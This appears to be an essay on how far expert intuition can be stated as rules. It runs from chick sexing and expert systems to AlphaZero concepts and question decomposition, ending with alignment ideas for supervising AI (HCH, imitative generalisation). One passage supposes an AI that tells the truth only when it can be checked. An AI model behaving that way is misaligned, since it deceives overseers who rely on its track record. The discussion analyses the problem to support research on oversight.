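Egg producers want to remove male chicks early because the males eat the feed and keep the females away from it. Outward signs of sex, such as the comb, appear only after about a month, so producers employ chick sexers. In the late 1920s, people in Japan discovered a difference that is visible on the first day, in a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent that sexers call the bead.

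The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a textbook figure of these beads on and off for almost twenty years without finding how the male and female ones differed. Then he read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson at work and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each picture (*Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, 1987). When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the male beads were convex (they bulged outwards) and the female ones were flat or concave. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

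Carlson told them where to look, and they worked out for themselves most of what to look for. Some other sexers had come close to stating it when they described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on a sheet that took about a minute to read. They told beginners to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look for the bead between their ends or just above. A male bead would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female one would look flat or like an upside-down pine tree. They included two drawings of each.

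Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chicks sorted 18 pictures by sex, nine male and nine female, and got no feedback. Half of them then read the sheet, and all 36 sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals with 18 to 36 years of full-time experience sorted the same pictures.

| Biederman and Shiffrar's results | Pictures right | Adjusted for how common each type is |
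|---|---|---|
| Beginners before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Beginners after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The beginners who did not read the sheet went from 59 to 54 per cent on their second attempt, so a second look does not explain the improvement.

After instruction, the beginners also had difficulty with the same pictures as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. Biederman and Shiffrar conclude that a brief instruction can convey much of what professionals have learned to see in these pictures. The professionals may not use the rule themselves, since they said that they matched each chick to remembered "types". In one picture, the camera angle made a concave female bead look convex, and all five professionals called it male. Either applying the rule or comparing the picture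 with remembered males would lead to that mistake.

### What the beginners had not learned

The share of the experts' advantage that the sheet conveyed comes to

(84 − 60.5) / (72 − 60.5) ≈ 2.0,

or twice the whole advantage. A minute of reading obviously did not make the beginners twice as skilled as people with decades of experience. The test had taken away most of what the professionals could do. On live birds they are right more than 98 per cent of the time, partly because they can press on a doubtful bead and watch how its shape changes. The pictures were still, in black and white, and came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. They were also the pictures in which Biederman and Shiffrar had found the rule, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works on new ones.

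If the instructed beginners could sex live chicks as accurately as they sorted the pictures, after the adjustment for common types, they would have about three quarters of the advantage of professionals who were 98 per cent accurate, or (89.8 − 65.3) / (98 − 65.3). But hatcheries needed higher accuracy than that. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each chick they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 99.4 per cent, the average of the professionals' best levels, a sexer earned about $7.84 per thousand chicks. At 89.8 per cent, she would have owed the hatchery almost $27 per thousand.

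The professionals estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and a little over three years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time on unusual types. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that when the shape of the bead is unclear, sexers rely on details that matter only for that type. If so, a one-sentence instruction is enough for sexing most chicks, but the exceptions require learning many separate patterns.

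They suggest that an album of rare types, with the important features marked, would greatly shorten training. None of the sexers they interviewed had ever seen a picture of the beads; all had learned by sexing live birds, which an expert then checked.

Rarity may not be the main obstacle, though. The least common male type in the survey the pictures were based on made up 0.58 per cent of males, so someone who sexes a million chicks a year would see nearly 3,000 of them. Either the types that take years to learn are much rarer than that, or sexers find them hard for some other reason. For example, they may never see two of them side by side, which an album would also help with.

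The sheet worked partly because it described a difference of kind. A convex bead looks convex from almost any angle, and people tell convex from concave quickly. They are slow and inaccurate at judging degrees, such as how long or how strongly curved something is. Biederman and Shiffrar give another example, using drawings of seven tanks. Every turret with a completely curved rear belongs to a Warsaw Pact tank, and a reader who learns this can sort all seven without a mistake. The sponginess that firefighters notice in a roof is a matter of degree, so a minute of instruction about it would probably achieve much less.

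### Impressions made of parts

An experienced sexer sees a male or a female at once, and doesn't seem to check the shape of the bead as the beginners did. Horsey thinks that she is still responding to separate cues, and he supports this with examples from other skills as well as the reading experiments described earlier. Birdwatchers can often identify a bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", even when it is too far away for them to make out any particular feature. A group of them once saw a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

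One missing part changed the whole impression. This would happen if the impression is made of parts, but it would also happen if birdwatchers compared a bird's whole outline with outlines they remembered.

Horsey has better evidence that teaching the parts helps. Most children work out how letters correspond to sounds without being taught, but they learn to read much better if somebody explains it. In 1940 Britain set up centres to train people to recognise aircraft. Enthusiasts who could already do this did not know how they had learned or how to teach it, so the trainers had to use trial and error. The skill could still be taught. Soldiers now learn particular features to look for and become faster and more accurate.

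Horsey adds that knowing the cues doesn't make someone an expert. A beginner who has learned that the marsh tit lacks the willow tit's wing patch may identify the bird correctly, but she deliberately looks for the patch. He suggests, following a model by Patricia Berretty and colleagues, that people check cues one at a time and rule out categories until one remains. If so, an expert would also need to have learned the most efficient order in which to check them. Biederman and Shiffrar did not test whether their beginners could become as fast as professionals.

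### Courses built from interviews

Some training designers base courses on the results of cognitive task analysis. In 2013 Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined the trials that had compared such courses with courses whose content came from other sources. Trainees on the courses based on cognitive task analysis did better by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, which, if scores follow a bell curve, puts the average trainee above about 81 per cent of those on the other courses. But there were few trials, and the results varied widely with the method of analysis and the kind of training.

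The trainees' advantage of 0.87 standard deviations is good evidence that interviews with experts recover something worth teaching, which fits the finding that surgeons omit many steps when they explain an operation unaided. It does not show how close the trainees came to the experts. For example, if an ordinary course produced an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and experts scored 95, the same advantage would bring the trainees to about 59. That gain would make the course well worth running, but the trainees would still be 36 points below the experts.

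Some of the advantage may also come from the effort put into these courses. A designer who has spent weeks interviewing experts will probably produce clearer materials and more realistic exercises than one who adapts an old manual, even if the experts' cues add little.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Computer programs in the 1970s could not use common sense to fill gaps in an instruction, as trainees can. So people who built *expert systems*, programs that apply if–then rules gathered from specialists, had to write down everything the program would need.

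Programs built on experts' stated rules sometimes performed well. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists assess treatments for ten patients with meningitis. The specialists judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. On these ten cases, rules that doctors had stated were enough for a program to match doctors without their experience. But a doctor still had to examine the patient and type in the findings, because MYCIN had rules for using the cues but could not detect them itself.

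Building an expert system took years. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, tested them on real cases and asked the specialist about the mistakes. Each correction could break rules that had worked before. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this research at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field.

The compressed-reasoning view can explain the difficulty, since specialists may have forgotten steps that a patient engineer could still recover. But if specialists use a large store of patterns, they would keep finding exceptions as long as they were shown cases. Slow progress alone does not show which account is right.

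A rule can work in a program and still leave out the specialist's reason for it. William Clancey found this when he tried to teach medical students with the rules from the program MYCIN. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN did not contain the explanation, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours them. A doctor could have explained this on request, but the engineers had not needed the explanation because MYCIN could apply the rule without it. A student who knows the reason will find the rule easier to remember, and can also see that stained teeth might be acceptable if the drug would save a child's life.

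### Rules from an expert and rules from his cases

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They had several hundred records of diseased plants, each diagnosed by a plant pathologist and described by 35 items such as the time of year, the condition of the leaves and the position of any sores on the stem. They interviewed the pathologist and turned his knowledge into rules. They also gave about 300 of the records to a program called AQ11, which searched for rules that would separate the diseases. They then tested both sets of rules on the remaining records.

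The program's rules ranked the correct disease first in nearly 98 per cent of cases, and the rules from the interview did so in about 72 per cent. One of the program's rules was roughly that a plant has rhizoctonia root rot if its leaves are normal but its stem is abnormal, with brown sores below the soil line. Anyone who can recognise these signs can apply that rule. Ian Witten and Eibe Frank report in their textbook *Data Mining* that the pathologist was so impressed that he replaced his own rules with the program's.

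The result is often presented as evidence that learning from data works better than asking experts, but it also shows more specifically what the pathologist could not state. Both sets of rules used the same 35 items, so he could describe a plant in words well enough for somebody to diagnose it. He could also diagnose it himself, but he could not accurately say which descriptions led him to which disease. Einhorn's pathologists were in a similar position with their biopsies, except that their overall ratings were also poor. The soybean expert also seems to have been able to recognise a good rule, much as Reilly and Doherty's students could pick out weights that they had failed to state.

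The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pathologist. The program learned from 300 cases in the same collection as the test cases, so it could pick up anything peculiar to those plants and that season's weather. The rules from the interview might have held up better in another year or state. An engineer building a real expert system would also have shown the pathologist the cases his rules got wrong and let him revise the rules. Later methods such as structured induction combine the two approaches by having an expert divide up the problem before a program learns the rules.

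The soybean study counts against the idea that a diagnosis experts can't explain must depend on something that can't be put into words. But it covered only a few diseases, which plant scientists already knew how to describe, and AQ11 could not have found a rule about a sign that nobody had recorded.

### Rubrics for language models

MYCIN could not apply a criterion such as "explains the risk in terms the patient will understand", but current language models can. Specialists now write rubrics, which are lists of such criteria, for judging answers in their field, and a model checks whether each answer meets them.

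One of the largest collections is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. In it, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. The model GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the points determine the answer's score. On a set of criteria that several doctors had agreed were important, the model's results matched doctors' judgments about as well as doctors matched one another.

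That result shows that a model can apply the criteria, but not that the total score matches a doctor's judgment of the whole answer. In an invented example, one answer meets nine criteria worth 2 points each but loses 10 points for recommending a dangerous dose, for a total of 8. A second answer meets only three of the criteria and scores 6. The first answer ranks higher, though most doctors would reject it outright. Like the weights in a linear formula, the points cannot make one fault decisive unless someone gives it a large enough penalty.

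Most of the criteria apply only to the conversation a doctor wrote them for. They record a judgement about one case more than a general skill, so a doctor would have to write new criteria for a new conversation. This resembles the mixed case, in which experts can state each piece of what they know but may never finish listing the pieces.

Helia Hashemi, Jason Eisner and colleagues tested overall verdicts more directly in *LLM-Rubric* (2024). They had a language model answer nine questions about conversations with a digital assistant, such as whether its replies were concise and cited good sources. The model's answers often differed from human judges' answers. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict each judge's ratings from the model's answers. On a four-point scale, it predicted the judges' overall satisfaction with a typical error of less than half a point, about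 half the error without this training.

The questions in the rubric were useful, but much of the accuracy came from data on how the judges had rated conversations. The system was in effect a model of the judge, with a language model supplying the cues. However, the judges were rating how satisfying a conversation was, and a doctor's or an engineer's verdict might be harder to predict.

Language models provide a weaker test of a list of cues than programs like MYCIN did. A language model has already been trained on medical textbooks and much else, so it may score well with little help from the rubric. Researchers would have to compare it with the same model grading without the rubric, just as Biederman and Shiffrar needed a comparison group of beginners who had not read their instruction sheet.

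### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Researchers can't interview it, but they can examine its network, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's internal activity. Human terms may cover less of the knowledge that matters most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* examined a later DeepMind network that plays without search and found that early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent.

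In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that human players did not already have. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it rates best and many that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity along both kinds of line and looked for a direction in that activity (a list of weights) that gave the best line a higher score than the others at every step.

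In a simplified example with invented numbers, the network's activity consists of three values, which are (2, 5, 1) after the chosen move and (4, 3, 1) after the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so they separate the two moves using only the second value. Schut and colleagues found such weights for whole sequences of moves, in layers with up to 16,384 values, and preferred weights that used as few values as possible. They call such a set of weights a concept.

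Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters.

The researchers tested whether each concept was teachable by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions, trained it on some example positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts, mostly because no suitable student existed for them.

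Schut and colleagues used a second filter to test for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games than during human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would have passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

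| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they chose AlphaZero's move 13 times out of 52 at first and 24 times out of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the sample is too small to show more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The improvement would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but its size would be much less certain.

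The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues compared the concept's examples with random positions when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught people. The grandmasters may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong in these puzzles, and so looked for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that players at this level always look for moves that are not obvious. They could have tested the possibility by including puzzles for a concept that the grandmaster had not studied.

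### Examples instead of reasons

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then moved it to e3. Later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players usually count as 9 points for 6. The sacrifice works because the pawn push exposed Black's king. According to Schut and colleagues, White would be lost if Black had not pushed the pawn.

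This is a good reason, and it fits into a few sentences. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster also explained that move clearly after seeing AlphaZero's continuation. It is much harder to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but they admit that their description may not capture it. A player could agree with that description and still not know when to move the bishop to g5.

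The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. If that was real learning, the grandmaster learned the concept from a program without anyone putting the general idea into words. AlphaZero's weights define the concept exactly, but the definition consists of thousands of numbers, which no player could use during a game.

A beginner with the chick-sexing sheet knows what to look for, so she can check the rule on new pictures, teach it to others or notice that it fails. The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. Nobody knows whether they found the pattern that AlphaZero's network represents or a different one that leads to the same moves. In a position unlike the examples, the two patterns could lead to different moves, and neither the grandmasters nor the researchers would know in advance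 which positions those were.

Schut and colleagues gave nobody a written description to learn from, so their experiment does not show that the concepts can't be stated. They taught with examples partly to avoid the risk of a bad explanation. The examples came with continuations, from which the grandmasters could work out why Black could not safely leave the bishop on g5 or take advantage of the missing queen. They could do this because they already knew an enormous amount about chess, and Schut and colleagues think other learners might need a different method of teaching.

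## Rebuilding a judgement from subquestions

A complete list of cues still doesn't show how an expert combines them into a judgement. Experiments on question decomposition make that step explicit too. Researchers combine the answers to subquestions with a fixed rule and compare the result with a judgement made all at once. If fast judgement is compressed reasoning, the combined answer should be about as good as the expert's own.

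### Highway engineers who wrote their own formulas

Many studies compare a person's intuition with a formula that a statistician calculated without mistakes. But people make mistakes when they reason step by step, so these studies don't show how well an expert's own analysis would do. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1987), in *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition*, compared experts' intuition with their own analysis. An earlier technical report, *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), gives the details.

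Twenty-one highway engineers judged how attractive and safe 40 stretches of two-lane country road in Colorado were, and how many vehicles an hour each could carry. They did this in three ways, at least a week apart. First they judged the roads from film strips. Next they used bar graphs of each road's features, such as lane width and curves per mile. Hammond and colleagues considered this second method a mixture of intuition and analysis. Finally, the engineers wrote formulas for calculating the answers from the same features.

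Hammond and colleagues took the right answers for attractiveness from ratings by 91 members of the public, those for safety from seven years of accident records, and those for capacity from the procedure in a standard engineering manual.

| Engineers who did best with their own formula | As written | After removing slips and inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 18 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Safety | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
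| Capacity | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Hammond and colleagues emphasise that about half the engineers judged safety and capacity better from the films or the bar graphs than with their formulas. However, if all three methods were equally good, the formula would come first for only a third of the engineers, or about seven, so the formulas did slightly better than expected by chance. The engineers also wrote the formulas last, after judging the same roads twice.

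A simple mistake could make a formula very inaccurate. One engineer meant to give the less important features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, which made them the most important. His safety formula had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accident rates. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula and got a correlation of −0.57. Correcting that and a smaller mistake would have raised it to 0.88, the best in the group. A formula repeats a mistake for every road, whereas someone watching the film would probably notice if he called a wide, straight road dangerous.

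The right-hand column of the table uses G from the lens model, which measures how well the engineers weighted the features, regardless of mistakes in the formulas or inconsistency in the ratings. By this measure, the formulas came first about as often as expected by chance. The engineers could apparently state weights about as good as the ones they used when they looked at a road. But G doesn't measure knowledge that a linear formula can't capture.

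The result for attractiveness was the most surprising. One engineer had warned that, if asked how he had made these judgements, he would have to say he didn't know. None of the engineers had tried to write such a formula before, and 15 of them used a weighted sum of the features because they could think of nothing better. Yet 18 of the 21 predicted the public's ratings better with the formula than from the films or the graphs.

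Hammond and colleagues explain that the public's ratings also followed an almost perfectly additive rule, and that a formula applies such a rule more consistently than a person does. The engineers' formulas also had the advantage of combining other people's perceptions, as Einhorn's formula did. Fourteen members of the public had looked at the films and rated the features that went into the formulas, such as the roads' colour and vegetation.

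### Estimating a number from its parts

In the simplest experiments on decomposition, people estimate a quantity that researchers can look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, and so on. The researchers then calculated the total from these answers.

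Armstrong and colleagues measured error as a ratio, so an estimate five times too high and one five times too low both score 5. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, the split version was clearly more accurate in nine and very slightly worse in one. For the amount of tobacco grown in a year, 64 per cent of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of the split ones.

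Splitting a question into subquestions helped most with the questions students found hardest. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of families in the country, which were already within about 40 per cent of the truth.

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong tested whether splitting a question into subquestions helps only when the answer is a very large number that people are unsure about. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten new problems.

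| Typical error ratio in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|
| *Small numbers* | | |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Yearly immigrants from Argentina | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| *Very large numbers* | | |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Men's trousers made in a year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
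| Athletic shoes made in a year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |

Splitting the question into subquestions made estimates worse for three of the four small numbers and better for five of the six large ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a typical improvement of about fourfold, which is still large.

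Splitting a question into parts can go wrong, as it did with the question about Argentine immigrants. People were as unsure about each part as about the total, so estimating the parts didn't help, and the errors multiplied.

### How accurate the parts must be

Suppose an estimate is the product of three parts, and measure errors in natural logarithms, so that multiplying the parts means adding their errors. If the errors are independent and each has a typical size of 0.5, the typical error of the product is

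√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.87.

If each part has an error of 0.7, the total error is √3 × 0.7 ≈ 1.21. For someone whose direct estimates have a typical error of 1.0, or a factor of about 2.7, splitting the question is therefore more accurate in the first case but not in the second. It is more accurate only when the error for each part is below 1/√3, or about 0.58.

The parts must be even more accurate if their errors tend to go in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that multiplying two estimates that are each 20 per cent too high gives a product 44 per cent too high. In the example with errors of 0.5, a correlation of 1/6 between the errors would cancel the benefit of splitting.

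These experiments give good reason to split up hard questions, but much less reason to think that splitting helps experts. It worked when people had almost no idea of the total and a fair idea of the parts. A skilled expert often judges the whole case well but may never have had to judge the parts separately. If a nurse can already tell with little error which babies are ill, her answer about each sign has to be more accurate than that before splitting helps. With 25 independent parts that multiply together, each answer would have to be five times as accurate as her direct judgement.

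However, experts' judgements are often not products. When people average several estimates of the same thing, independent errors tend to cancel out, and when they add up weighted cues, a mistake about one cue may matter very little. This is why the engineers' formulas for attractiveness worked so well. So whether splitting a judgement into subquestions helps depends on both the answers and the rule for combining them.

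Armstrong and colleagues wrote the subquestions for their students, which may have helped them. In a small additional test, 11 students who had to split two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 who were given the subquestions, although the difference could have been due to chance.

### An expert's questions and a program's answers

In the 1980s, Alen Shapiro, a student of the computer scientist Donald Michie in Edinburgh, used chess endgames to separate knowing what to ask from knowing how to answer. A computer can work out the correct result of every position in a small endgame, so he could check any set of rules completely. He called his method structured induction.

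One of his endgames had a white king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against a black king and rook. The program had to decide whether White could win. A chess expert broke this into subproblems, such as whether White could safely capture the rook and whether Black could delay the pawn with a particular kind of attack. For each subproblem, the expert named the relevant features and gave examples with their answers, and the program worked out a rule from them. If two examples had the same features but different answers, the program reported the clash, and the expert had to add a feature that told them apart.

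This division makes learning much easier. Suppose that 36 yes-or-no features, about the number Shapiro used, describe a position. There are then 2³⁶, or nearly 69 billion, possible descriptions. If the expert instead names nine subproblems that depend on four features each, they have only 9 × 2⁴ = 144 cases between them. The main question then depends on nine answers, which can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. (The division into equal groups of four is a simplification.)

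The expert supplied the outline but did not have to state the rules. Like the soybean pathologist, he found it easier to classify examples than to explain how he did it. The resulting rules were short enough for a chess player to read. Programs that learned endgames without an outline tended to produce large decision trees that even strong players could not follow.

Shapiro's results suggest that experts can often name the right subquestions even if they can't say how they answer them. An interviewer who asked only for rules would miss this. But naming subquestions is easiest in a field that already has names for them, and chess players have been discussing endgames in books for centuries.

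Stephen Muggleton later reversed the roles with Duce, a program he described in 1987. Duce searched for combinations of features that would shorten the description of the examples, and an expert judged whether each combination meant anything. Muggleton used it to reorganise the knowledge in Shapiro's endgame, and the chess expert Ivan Bratko found the concepts it proposed meaningful. So an expert may recognise a subquestion that they can't name.

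### The Ramanujan objection

In alignment research, the people who answer the subquestions also have to think of them. HCH, for example, is an idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, with no outline supplied from outside. Paul Christiano hoped that such a tree could understand whatever a comparable AI system knew, and so could supervise that system. But Alex Zhu saw no reason to think a tree could reproduce the intuitions of someone like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan.

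Zhu accepted that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved most of them, but he doubted that explicit steps could have produced them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made the same point on a podcast quoted in the essay *Intuition*. Ramanujan would hear a hard problem, ask what the answer should look like, decide that it should be a continued fraction and then find the right one. Shah said that this "does not sound very decomposable".

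A friend read Ramanujan a magazine puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The numbers of the houses to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers of those to its right. The task is to find that house's number.

This example breaks down into steps rather easily. If the house is number x and the street has n houses, the condition becomes

x² = n(n + 1)/2,

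which can be rewritten as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, a famous type of problem whose solutions come from a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator. The one for √2 produces a series of approximations, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on, that includes 577/408. Setting 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408 gives house 204 in a street of 288.

A mathematician who knew Pell's equation well might see most of this within a minute. Ramanujan had spent years on continued fractions, and Bruce Berndt, who edited his notebooks, believed that Ramanujan had worked out his results step by step. So the puzzle is only weak evidence that nobody could break his thinking down.

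The objection doesn't depend on Ramanujan, though. The steps are easy to follow once somebody has written them out, but a person facing the original puzzle has to think of rewriting the equation in that form, and someone who has never seen Pell's equation has no particular reason to. Knowing what to ask is part of the skill here, as it is in Shapiro's endgames.

### Skills that nobody can divide further

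*Intuition* argues that intuition is not a special way of thinking. People say they know something by intuition when they can't explain it afterwards, but even when they can, they are unaware of nearly all the steps their brain took. Nobody can observe how they recall that 8 × 5 is 40 or picture a hammer. The essay calls such abilities primitives, because a person experiences each as a single step.

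A tree can divide a question only until it reaches tasks that its members can do in one step. If their skills at that level aren't enough to solve the problem, the members have to acquire better ones. According to *Intuition*, people mostly do so through talent and long experience, which may take thousands of hours, far more than any member of the tree has. The tree could start with copies of an expert, but it would then be largely limited to the skills she already had.

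This is a good argument that splitting up a question can't give any one member of a group an expert's intuition. It is less convincing about the whole tree of subquestions, because the group may be able to do slowly and on paper what an expert does in one step. Most people can't multiply 351 by 5,019 in their heads, but they can multiply 5,019 by 300, 50 and 1 and add the results.

Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, uses this multiplication as an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. It imagines workers who each have 15 minutes and can pass subquestions to other workers. They can also pass on a pointer, a label that stands for information too large to read, such as a book. Ought notes that enough workers with these two abilities could carry out any computation a computer can.

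In principle, then, the workers could imitate an expert exactly. They could even run the chess network that plays without searching, by dividing up the arithmetic on its 270 million parameters. The tree would play the network's moves, but it would be useless for supervising an AI system because no worker would know why a move was good.

If the members had to understand the network, they might need to do an enormous amount of work. In Christiano's proposal, a tree could match any computation of a given size using only a few times as much computation. The researcher Wei Dai replied that working out how and why a complicated process succeeds could take vastly more effort than running it. Suppose that an intuition takes 1,000 small steps. If understanding it takes ten times as many steps, the tree needs 10,000. If the number of steps needed is the square of the original number, the tree needs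 a million, and for an intuition of 10,000 steps it would need 100 million.

The work on chess networks makes Dai's worry reasonable. Researchers have needed several studies to establish that Leela's network represents some future moves, and they still can't explain most of what it computes in a fraction of a second. This doesn't prove that the effort must grow so fast, because they may lack good methods.

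### Relearning a skill and trusting one

Christiano conceded that some human abilities can't be broken into parts, and he credited Dai with the clearest version of the argument. A person may have learned a task from experience in a way that leaves the method only in her brain, where she can use it only on the kind of input she learned it from. If so, short written subquestions give nobody access to the method.

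He answers that the tree needs a good method of learning from data and doesn't have to recover her particular skill. If it has the records she learned from, it can learn the task from scratch, perhaps by a different route. He therefore thinks the important question is whether people who had never trained for the task could learn it together.

Reflection can't replace the records if the skill depends on facts about the world. The nurses in Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study knew that some signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults. A tree of intelligent people who had only studied adults could discuss infection indefinitely without discovering this.

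Mathematics and chess are different, since the rules determine every answer. A tree with unlimited time could work out everything Ramanujan knew about continued fractions, or calculate any chess position to the end. With a realistic amount of time, it would need the results of earlier work, much as DeepMind's network learned from positions that Stockfish had searched.

Christiano also pointed out that the people in a tree may use an intuition they can't explain if it has a good record. They can ask how often a mathematician's hunches turned out to be true, although this won't show what knowledge the hunches were based on.

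A system's record is also an inadequate guide when the tree has to rely on answers it can't check. Suppose the system might always tell the truth, or might do so only when someone can check. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record on the checked cases, so by Bayes' rule a perfect record of any length leaves their relative probability unchanged. Christiano recognised this problem, which is why he wanted the tree to understand the system's knowledge as well as its record.

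### Writing a body of knowledge from data

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed a way for people to learn from more data than anyone could study. Beth Barnes explained and developed the idea in 2021 under the name *imitative generalisation*. A computer searches for a long text, called Z, that would help people predict the data. People then use the best version of Z to judge new cases, and an AI system learns to imitate their judgements.

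The search gives each possible text the score

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).

P(Z) is how plausible people find the text Z before they see the data. For each case, xᵢ is the available information, yᵢ is what happened, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) is the probability someone who believed Z would have assigned to yᵢ. A good text is therefore plausible and makes its readers good at predicting.

Suppose a hospital has the records of newborns who may have an infection. (The numbers are invented.) One text says that babies show the same signs as adults, and doctors give it a prior probability of 1 in 100. Another says that some signs are reversed, which they think has a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Readers of the first text give an average probability of 0.6 to what really happened to each baby, and readers of the second give 0.7. After ten babies, the scores, in natural logarithms, are

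First text: −4.6 + 10 × (−0.51) = −9.7

Second text: −6.9 + 10 × (−0.36) = −10.5.

The first text still has the higher score at this point, but after 100 babies the scores are about −55.7 and −42.6, so the text with the reversed signs scores much higher. (For simplicity, this treats the average as if every baby had received the same probability.) The doctors would have learned something from the records that they could not have found by questioning themselves.

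Readers can also check Z in a way they can't with a trained network. If a network had learned to predict infection from the brand of thermometer on a particular ward, people might not notice until the hospital bought new thermometers. Someone who reads in Z that a brand of thermometer causes infection will reject the claim as implausible. This is the main reason Christiano and Barnes want people to learn from the data instead of training a network on it directly.

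For a difficult subject, Z might be much too long for one person to read, so a tree of people would have to divide it up. Christiano and Barnes also considered replacing the text with a neural network that answers questions about it. That brings back some of the original problem, because people would need to know whether the network's answers described everything it had learned.

The proposal also assumes that the useful patterns can be expressed in a form that helps people predict. A writer can explain that some signs are reversed in newborns, but perhaps no text could teach a reader what a sick baby looks like or how a spongy roof feels. Z could include pictures, which would help in some cases. If predictions made with the best Z were still much worse than those of a network trained on the same records, the gap would be a good measure of how much of the skill people had failed to put into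 a usable form.

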